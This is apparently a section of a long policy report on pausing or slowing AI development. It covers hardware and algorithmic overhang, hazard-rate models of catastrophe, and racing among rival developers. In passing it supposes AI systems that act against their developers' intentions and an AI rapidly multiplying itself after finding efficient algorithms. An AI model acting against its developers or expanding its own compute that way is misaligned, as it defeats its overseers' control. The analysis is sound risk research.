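AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so X arrives at year 9, delayed by the full three years of the pause. In the second, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. If they do so within a year, they make four years of progress in that year, and X still arrives at year 6. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where.

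| Speed of progress after the pause | X arrives | Delay to X | Time from end of pause to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | Year 9 | 3 years | 4 years |
| Twice the old rate | Year 7 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Four times the old rate | Year 6 | None | 1 year |

If developers catch up fully after a pause, safety researchers get no extra time in total. They spend three more years with the models of year 2 and three fewer years with stronger ones. If a year of research is equally useful at every level of capability, the pause makes no difference. If researchers learn more from stronger models, the pause does harm.

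A pause can be worthwhile even if progress speeds up afterwards. If progress resumes at twice the old rate, researchers gain three years with the weaker models and lose two with the stronger ones, so the pause helps unless a year with the stronger models is worth more than one and a half years with the weaker ones. If progress resumes at the old rate, the pause helps as long as researchers learn anything during it.

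Developers would probably catch up faster after a long pause than after a short one. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months after two years of full compliance. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so developers can make the same progress more quickly when they resume.

The effect also depends on how close AI is to a dangerous level when the pause ends. Suppose X is further away, at a level AI would normally reach at year 8. Developers who catch up by year 6 then continue at the old rate and still take two years to reach X. The pause neither delays X nor shortens the last two years before it. In the original example, AI reaches X just as developers finish catching up, so the last year's worth of progress before X takes only three months.

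This is a problem for the plan to save a slowdown for crunch time. A late pause gives researchers the most informative models to study, but when it ends, developers use up the overhang while crossing the most dangerous levels. Whoever runs a late pause would therefore need to control how it ends as well as when it begins.

The offsetting advantage of rapid progress is that the world spends less time with each dangerous system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models this trade-off, notes that catching up faster could still add risk if danger per month rises more than proportionally with speed.

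### When developers could catch up

According to AI Impacts, a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if progress can then return to roughly where it would have been. A permanent cap that nobody could evade would leave spare hardware, but it would do no harm.

A cap could end suddenly if the government failed to extend it before it expired, or if a court struck it down. A government might also repeal it because public opinion changed or a foreign rival made an alarming advance. AI Impacts thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable. Evasion also becomes easier as chips spread, because more organisations can then train models above the limit.

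Developers would also need to be willing to spend much more on a single run. In the three-year example, 35 times as much hardware is available, but they would have to pay to use it. AI Impacts again describes two extremes. At one, developers can turn money efficiently into compute, and capability depends only on training compute, so a company with enough money could jump ahead at once. At the other, money spent on a run much larger than any previous one is almost entirely wasted. A pause might reduce the money available, since better models bring in revenue and investors, but companies that had spent the pause selling the use of existing models could still have plenty.

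It is also unclear whether training runs can grow so much in one jump, because developers normally learn from one large run before starting the next. AI Impacts gives the example of a run of 10^28 FLOP (arithmetic operations), which would go better if the developer had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. A related question is how good GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been nearly as good, its quality came mostly from compute, and a large jump is possible. If it would have been much worse, the lessons of the intervening years mattered more, and developers would need time to learn similar lessons after a pause.

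AI progress also speeds up further progress, and a pause interrupts this. New models help researchers write code, and they also bring in revenue, attract talented staff and generate training data. Companies that missed three years of these benefits could not get them all back by switching on more chips. AI Impacts therefore considers full catch-up even less realistic than it first appears.

It also expresses doubt that history offers a close parallel, though past restrictions give some indirect evidence. For now, it is most reasonable to expect partial catch-up, where progress is faster than usual for a while after the pause but X still arrives later than it would have without one. The middle row of the table is closest to this.

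### Whether the rush outweighs the delay

A pause directly delays AI progress, but it can also create an overhang of chips as a side effect. It makes catastrophe more likely only if the overhang does more harm than the delay does good. An opponent of a pause therefore has to show that some chips would be available afterwards, that developers would use them quickly, and that the time lost near dangerous levels of capability would be worth more than the time gained earlier.

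The delay is largest relative to the overhang if dangerous AI would otherwise have come very soon. Suppose that AI would have reached X at year 4, during the pause. Even if progress afterwards ran at four times the old rate, X would arrive at year 5.5, six months after the pause ended and a year and a half later than it would have without the pause. People who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have less reason to worry about overhang than people who expect it in decades, at least if both are considering a pause that starts now.

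A pause could also make the overhang smaller than a simple projection suggests. If companies could not train larger models, they would have less reason to order chips, build data centres and hire researchers, so some of the projected hardware would never be built. Many of these steps also have to happen in sequence, since chip factories must be built before they can supply data centres.

How much a pause on AI training would reduce chip production depends on what else people want chips for. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, according to Second Thoughts. In 2026, demand for chips to run existing AI models was also enormous. A one-year pause would probably reduce production only slightly, because customers would still want chips and factories already under construction would still open. A ten-year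 pause might reduce it a lot, but would also give hardware much more time to accumulate.

Overhang does most harm if takeoff would otherwise have been slow. Developers need time to train and test a large model, so they cannot use up an overhang overnight. If an overhang cuts takeoff from two years to six months, researchers lose a year and a half of crunch time, but they may lose almost nothing if takeoff would have lasted only six months anyway. Altman's argument therefore matters most to people who think takeoff can be gradual.

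Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that developers should advance as quickly as possible so that the smartest AIs always need most of the world's hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand AIs smarter than people. AI could become far more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

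On this view, using all the available hardware doesn't prevent a hardware overhang. If a new algorithm cuts the compute an AI needs by a factor of a thousand, it frees 99.9 percent of the hardware that had been in use.

Training causes a similar problem because it takes far more hardware than running the finished model. A commenter on AI Impacts' article guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight, so the training chips could then have run 1,250 copies. The commenter also estimates that a model three times as large would need nine times as many chips to train but only three times as many to run each copy. The developer could then run 3,750 copies, so racing ahead to larger models would make this overhang bigger.

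These points are persuasive against racing but less so as a defence of every pause, because a pause could add to the hardware surplus that developers would have had anyway. A new algorithm that frees up 99.9 percent of the world's chips is more dangerous if there are 35 times as many chips.

Another argument on the page is that a rapid succession of smarter AIs is a poor way to learn how to make AI safe, even if none of them is smart enough to kill everyone. Belrose would disagree, because she thinks researchers learn by testing and correcting real systems. But her view supports building stronger models slowly enough for researchers to study each one, and a race to use up hardware might not leave time for that.

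### Designing a slowdown with less overhang

Since limiting one input lets others accumulate, a government could limit several at once. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an international agreement along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train some well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

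The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues regard this ban as regrettable but necessary, because AI could keep improving through better algorithms if only compute were limited. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then after five years a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Progress could also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

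If the research ban worked, it would prevent most of an algorithmic overhang. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The ban would still be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a few people can work out a new algorithm in private and wait for the ban to end, while thousands of chips take up space and use a lot of electricity.

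The draft does much less to prevent a hardware overhang. It requires countries to locate existing chips and track new ones, but it doesn't stop production, because people would still use chips to run current AI systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could leave the agreement and try to build superintelligence quickly with its existing chips. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips for their benefits and rely on monitoring and enforcement. The halt they envisage could last for decades, and a very large stock of hardware could build up in that time.

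That stock matters less if the agreement ends as they intend. They suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, when faster progress would be less dangerous. The stock matters far more if the agreement collapses before anyone has solved alignment. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, fears that takeoff could be very fast if countries left a lot of compute unused during an agreement that then lapsed. Bostrom also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and he thinks the timing and execution of a pause are crucial. In a 2026 analysis from the standpoint of people already alive, he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a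 badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

A government could also lift a cap gradually. AI Impacts prefers a slowly rising cap, or safety audits of training runs, to a fixed cap that suddenly disappears. In the three-year example, the government could let the cap double every seven months after the pause instead of allowing a 35-fold jump. Developers would take another three years to use the extra hardware. If the government also kept algorithms from improving too quickly, AI would roughly follow the first model, with progress resuming at the old rate and X arriving at year 9.

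Ending a pause gradually requires the government to keep enforcing the limit when developers have the most to gain from breaking it. At the end of a three-year pause, every large developer could train a model with 35 times the permitted compute. A ceiling that rises slowly from the beginning, like the speed limit Rodriguez describes, would create a smaller gap, though hardware would still accumulate if chip production grew faster than the ceiling.

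Limiting chip production would address the hardware overhang directly. In 2010, Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, as a possible precaution, but he doubted that anyone would want it. Such a limit would be easier to aim at AI in 2026, because the most capable AI chips are specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. It would also be more expensive, because people already want more of those chips than factories can make.

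## Mathematical models of how pace changes cumulative risk

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people for longer to whatever dangerous systems already exist, and it may lead to a rush afterwards. Economists have modeled these effects mathematically to see which is largest. The answer depends mainly on how danger changes with the speed of progress and on how much safety research achieves.

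### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

These models start with a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over every month gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. When H is small, the two numbers are close: a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of 11 percent. They separate as H grows, and a cumulative hazard of 1.386 means a probability of 75 percent.

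State hazard is the danger that builds up each month a system of a given capability exists. An AI that might act against its developers' intentions has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard is the danger added by each advance to a more capable system, since nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two hazards to the dangers of mountaineering. Each day at high altitude is dangerous even for climbers who stay in their tents, and each stretch of climbing carries the risk of a fall, however long it takes.

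Suppose AI has to pass through ten levels of capability before the danger ends. State hazard is 0.01 a month, step hazard is 0.02 for each level, and safety research has no effect on either. If each level takes a month, state hazard adds up to 0.10 and step hazard to 0.20, so H is 0.30 and the probability of catastrophe is 26 percent. If developers go half as fast, state hazard doubles to 0.20 but step hazard stays at 0.20, so H rises to 0.40 and the probability to 33 percent.

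In general, without safety learning,

H = sum over levels of (state hazard per month × months at that level) + sum over levels of step hazard

In this model, a uniformly slower path raises total state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged, which makes catastrophe more likely. A slowdown can reduce risk only if another condition also holds, such as people learning how to make AI safer in the meantime, people stopping for good and avoiding the later steps, or step hazard depending on speed after all.

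### Whether safety comes from progress or from time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole, over an unlimited future. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. If it eventually falls, the world is passing through a temporary "time of perils", and getting through it faster makes survival more likely. Stopping progress permanently would make catastrophe inevitable, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. A return to the technology of 1924 might be safer at first, but people would then have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

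Faster progress can still increase near-term danger by bringing risky technologies forward. In slides for a talk on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. A slowdown could therefore lower the risk up to 2035 but raise the eventual risk, even if safety methods got no worse.

Their result assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up or slows down together. A slowdown aimed at AI wouldn't do this, because it would delay dangerous systems without necessarily delaying the work that makes them safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this difference is decisive. Safety improves with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

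hazard = A × (1 + t)^(−2)

If the level of technology, A, grows with time, t, as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard adds up without limit and catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think safety is more likely to improve with wealth. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Danger can then rise and later fall as technology advances, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

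The benefit of speed is small in the example they simulate. The hazard has risen to about 0.1 percent a year by now, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65 percent. They also assume that governments choose the best safety policy given how much those governments value the future, and they concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

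For AI, the question is whether safety research advances with capability or with time. If researchers can learn only from stronger systems, as Belrose suggests, AI progress itself produces much of the safety. Yudkowsky thought they need years of theoretical work, which would mean that safety improves with time and rapid AI progress outpaces it.

### A model with safety research

Gan builds a model in which gaining safety knowledge mostly takes time. It covers one developer during takeoff, the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), applies the same approach to companies racing each other.

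The hazard in any month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

- F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month of having a system with capability F.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained.
- Speed is the amount of capability gained per month, so k(F) × speed is the step hazard per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains once researchers have applied it.

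When safety knowledge, S, is 0, the full hazard remains. Raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard. The same knowledge makes every later system safer, so early research keeps reducing the hazard throughout takeoff.

The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, and AI also makes that research ten times as productive by the end of takeoff as at the start. Compute grows eightfold over 18 months, so research speeds up by a factor of about 28 (the square root of 8, times 10).

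Three quarters of the cumulative hazard therefore falls in the last three months of takeoff, when AI covers the upper half of its capability range. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 when takeoff begins to 1.20 when it finishes. State and step hazard contribute equally at full speed.

With 5 percent of compute, safety research raises S by 0.086 a month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute helps, but with sharply diminishing returns:

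learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5 percent)

If the developer gave all its compute to safety, safety researchers would have 20 times their usual compute but would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers also learn by observing their deployed systems. These assumptions already include much of the claim that money and chips can't replace calendar time.

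### A pause of twelve months

Gan considers a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff, continues safety research at its usual rate, and then follows its original path. He assumes that compute does not grow during the pause, so no hardware overhang builds up.

Without the pause, cumulative hazard is 1.386. During the pause, S rises by 12 × 0.086, or about 1.03, so only e^(−1.03), or 35.6 percent, of the later hazard remains. That cuts it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds some state hazard, but the first system is not very dangerous, so the addition is only 0.018:

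0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511

1 − e^(−0.511) = 40 percent

Gan took two probabilities of catastrophe from the judgments of the AI Futures Project: 75 percent without a pause and 40 percent with a 12-month pause. He then calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce the risk by that much, and got 8.3 percent a month. The 40 percent is therefore an input used to fit the model rather than a finding. If the judgment had been 60 percent instead, the same equation would have given about 3.6 percent a month.

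The AI Futures Project's 40 percent applied to a system of regulation in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan, not the AI Futures Project, assumed that this could be treated as a 12-month pause.

The calculation does show what makes another month of waiting worthwhile:

net benefit of a month = (S gained in the month × hazard still ahead) − state hazard of waiting

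At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Later, the existing system is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. With the usual amount of safety research, another month of waiting does more harm than good after month 15.9 of the 18. If the developer moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, waiting remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, waiting remains worthwhile only until month 14.8.

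Gan's results are less favourable to a late pause than the crunch-time argument, which compares only how much researchers learn. A late pause also exposes people to a more dangerous system while it lasts, and what researchers learn comes too late to protect people from earlier systems.

Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which safety researchers get the compute that capability researchers would have used. Afterwards, the developer follows its original schedule a year late. The table shows the best time to begin the pause, depending on whether safety research becomes more productive and whether old findings still apply to new systems.

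| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that carries over from start to end | Best month to begin | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 27% |

Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when stronger systems teach researchers more and half of the early findings would otherwise become obsolete. Even then, pausing at once would leave a probability of 30 percent, only three points higher than delaying would. The case for delaying would be stronger if even less of the early research carried over, or if productivity rose much more than threefold.

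### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan also considers the case where safety research has no effect, so S stays at zero. He keeps the full-speed probability at 75 percent and compares several policies.

| Policy | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Fixed compute floors, leaving 7.7% for capability research | +5.4 points |
| Capability researchers may use only AI that is at least 21 months old | +16.8 points |
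| More compute for safety, all of it taken from customers | No change |
| 12-month pause from the start | −4.7 points |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | +7.7 points |

Compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, stretch takeoff from 18 months to 30, so people spend longer with each intermediate system. As the basic result predicts, this raises state hazard but doesn't change step hazard. The rule that restricts researchers to old AI does more harm because it slows progress most near the end of takeoff, when AI would otherwise improve fastest and each extra month is most dangerous.

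An early pause reduces risk even when researchers learn nothing from it, because compute keeps growing. Spending twelve months with the first system adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. By then the developer has four times as much compute, so it can resume research at twice the speed. It passes through the dangerous later levels more quickly, which reduces the state hazard by 0.201. The net fall of 0.173 reduces the probability from 75 to 70.3 percent, and takeoff ends only 5.2 months later.

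A pause reduces risk by about the same amount whenever it begins, but the risk added by waiting grows as AI becomes more capable. The two amounts are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the overall risk.

In this case a hardware overhang is helpful, because losing crunch time does no harm if safety research achieves nothing. The result depends on Gan's further assumption that going faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

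### If danger grows faster than speed

In Gan's formula, a developer that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, so the total is the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other possibilities by raising speed to a power, ζ (the Greek letter zeta):

step hazard per month ∝ speed^ζ

step hazard per level ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, total step hazard doesn't depend on speed. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in a model that compares developing new technology to Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times people pull the trigger, not how quickly. Going faster reduces total step hazard if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1.

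The next table uses the ten-level example again. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the step hazard per month and halves the number of months, so the total step hazard doubles.

| Levels per month | Total state hazard | Total step hazard, ζ = 1 | H, ζ = 1 | Total step hazard, ζ = 2 | H, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
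| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If ζ is 1, going faster is always safer, but if ζ is 2, the safest speed is about 0.7 levels a month. Going slower than that adds more state hazard than it removes in step hazard, and going faster adds more step hazard than it removes in state hazard.

This could make Gan's early pause harmful instead of helpful. He doesn't report this case, but a rough calculation is possible from his equations. Suppose ζ is 2, safety research still achieves nothing, and the hazards at full speed are the same as before. Catching up after the pause then adds about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.201 of state hazard that the pause avoids. The probability of catastrophe rises to about 78 percent instead of falling to 70 percent.

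Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could be above 1 because developers who release systems in quick succession have less time to test each one before using it to build the next. It could be below 1 if the same safety measures can cover several advances.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good government response can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1, because greater danger gives the government a reason to spend more on safety. Once people are already giving up some consumption for safety, the value of ζ above which a brief acceleration adds risk rises from 1 to

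1 + β / (γ − 1)

β measures how strongly those sacrifices reduce the hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With the values in their simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5. But they warn that this relies on safety measures that protect against several dangers for the price of one. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, because it costs the same however many risky biology experiments are under way. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy does not. Testing AI is more like the equipment, since each new system needs its own tests.

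In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, this rate can be finite if step hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of growth, but it stays above zero as long as any state hazard exists. 2PM takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That doesn't follow, because a safest rate above zero rules out stopping forever as the safest option but could still be much slower than the current pace of AI development.

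### Learning first, then resuming on schedule

If safety research works, growing compute may be best used for safety instead of catching up. In one such policy, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer gives all its compute to safety research for up to a year and holds capability constant. It then follows the original 18-month path, with every advance delayed by the length of the learning period.

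After a year, the developer has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. In the safest version, the other 87.5 percent goes to safety research. The compute overhang, which could have driven a rush, then adds to safety knowledge, but only if the developer doesn't use it to go faster.

Gan tests whether this would let a government keep two promises at once. The hazard must never exceed a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and no advance may come more than 12 months late. The government doesn't know how productive safety research is, so its plan has to work even at the lowest productivity it can't rule out, which Gan calls the productivity bound.

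Both promises hold under learn-then-replay if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value of 8.3 percent a month. At exactly 0.69, S reaches 4.74 by the end of takeoff, which reduces the final hazard by a factor of about 114, just enough to reach the ceiling. The probability of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at the fitted productivity. Below 0.57, no policy can satisfy both promises. Gan does not establish whether any policy can between 0.57 and 0.69.

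The 75 percent at full speed assumes the fitted productivity, so it is not strictly comparable with the 8 percent. If safety research has half the fitted productivity and the systems are just as dangerous, full speed is also riskier, with a 93.5 percent probability of catastrophe.

Under the policy, customers would get no AI services from the developer for 30 months, which Gan estimates would reduce the value of services over five years by 13 percent. He also finds a version with a smaller loss for a government that is confident safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value. In this version, the developer learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This reduces the five-year value of services by 4.1 percent and, if productivity equals the fitted value, leaves an 8 percent probability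 of catastrophe.

Gan's assumption that compute grows regardless is hardest to accept here. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for twice as many chips every six months, unless investors or a government covered the cost. The policy also depends on early findings remaining useful. If half of them became obsolete during takeoff, safety research would have to be about 7 percent more productive than the fitted value for learn-then-replay to achieve both promised results.

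### How much the results vary

Gan repeats the comparison with ten versions of how safety research works. Some make the research more or less productive. In others, early findings become obsolete, safety research also improves capability, or danger continues after takeoff. He adjusts each policy to cause at most a 12-month delay, except for moving compute from customers to safety, which causes none. All ten versions start from a 75 percent probability at full speed.

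| Policy | Fall in the original version (points) | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors for customers and safety | 59 | 15 | 71 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 55 | 21 | 68 |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | 29 | 7 | 44 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10 | −24 | 74 |
| Only older AI for capability research | 7 | −12 | 36 |

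A negative number means that the policy makes catastrophe more likely. Policies that move compute into safety research early reduce the risk in all ten versions. The compute floors, which raised the risk when safety research achieved nothing, now cut it by at least 15 points, because even the least productive version sets research productivity at a quarter of the fitted value. At one hundredth of the fitted value, the floors again raise the probability of catastrophe, from 75 to 79.6 percent. This kind of slowdown therefore helps only if safety research works reasonably well, but it doesn't have to work as well as Gan assumes.

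The ceiling gives the most erratic results. If safety research is weak, the developer must go very slowly to stay below the ceiling, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more risk than a high hazard over a few. With the original ceiling and half the fitted productivity, the delay grows from 12 months to 25, and the probability rises by 6.6 percentage points.

Even the direction of that last result depends on how Gan compares the cases. When he lowers productivity, he normally adjusts the hazards to keep the full-speed probability at 75 percent. If he leaves the hazards unchanged, full speed becomes much more dangerous, and the same ceiling reduces the probability by 5.4 points, from 93.5 to 88.1 percent. The delay is then almost 33 months, so the ceiling still causes more delay than promised.

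Step hazard doesn't rise more than proportionally with speed in any of the ten versions, so they leave out the case in which catching up is most dangerous. They also keep the equal split between state and step hazard at full speed. Slow policies would look worse if more of the danger came from waiting.

Gan's paper and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's are both working papers, and their numbers illustrate how the models behave rather than estimate the actual risk from AI. Gan calls his inputs judgments and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of its output.

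Some of the conclusions hold when those inputs change. Gan reran the model with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the productivity needed to keep both promises didn't change. Doubling the length of takeoff to 36 months changed the size of the effects somewhat but reversed only one of his main comparisons. If safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of this slower takeoff would lower the probability by 2.3 points instead of 4.7, and a pause could begin as late as month 30 without raising the risk.

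## Whether slower arrival leaves more competitors

A developer that paused for a year would have to assume that any rivals would use the time to catch up. If they succeeded, several companies or countries would hold the most advanced AI when it became powerful enough to determine who runs the world. Some people oppose slowing down because they think it would make this multipolar outcome more likely and more dangerous.

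### When a lead is decisive

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the number of competitors depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before another one starts, and it could then stop the rest. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, in which slightly weaker AI transforms the economy before the first extremely powerful systems arrive. Whoever built those systems would then face rivals whose AI was nearly as capable.

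Whether a rival starts takeoff before the leader finishes depends on how long the lead is compared with takeoff. With a six-month lead and a three-month takeoff, the leader finishes three months before its rival starts. In Gan's model takeoff lasts 18 months, so a rival on the same path six months behind would be 12 months into its own takeoff when the leader finished. A calculation from his equations puts the rival at only 29 percent of the capability range by then, because most of the progress comes at the end. Even so, it would already have automated software engineering.

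Slower progress doesn't automatically change this. If everyone goes half as fast, the lead grows to 12 months and takeoff lengthens to 36, and the rival has still covered 29 percent of the range when the leader finishes. Slower arrival leaves more competitors only if followers slow down less than the leader, or if newcomers have time to join. Both can happen if only the leader slows down. Even in a general slowdown, chips may keep getting cheaper and methods may keep spreading, which helps whoever is behind.

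### Why people disagree about having more competitors

If only one company or government controlled superintelligence, nobody else could restrain it. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a decisive Chinese lead would probably produce a single global dictator. Several competitors could keep one another in check. A gradual takeoff would also give more warning, because accidents with weaker systems would happen while other people could still respond.

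However, every extra developer is another possible source of catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 23 percent. Competitors may also cut back on safety to get ahead, and agreements are harder to reach with more parties. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* cites earlier research finding that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake.

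*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

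Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the cost:

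s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, teams take every precaution. When μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
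| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability over the second team, divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20 percent chance of disaster, but a lead of 0.2 gives 60 percent. This is the clearest argument against letting rivals catch up, because a team with a narrow lead could lose it by being careful.

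The model assumes that the first AI decides the outcome, though, which fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one. If takeoff is slow, a country that comes second may still be powerful enough to protect itself, so it has less to fear from losing. Slower arrival could therefore raise the number of teams (n) and lower their enmity (e). In the formula above, doubling n and halving e leaves safety unchanged. The model also leaves out time for teams to learn, which is the main benefit that supporters of delay expect.

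### Whether followers keep going when the leader slows

The most important followers in practice are Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to a December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis. Epoch AI compares public release dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

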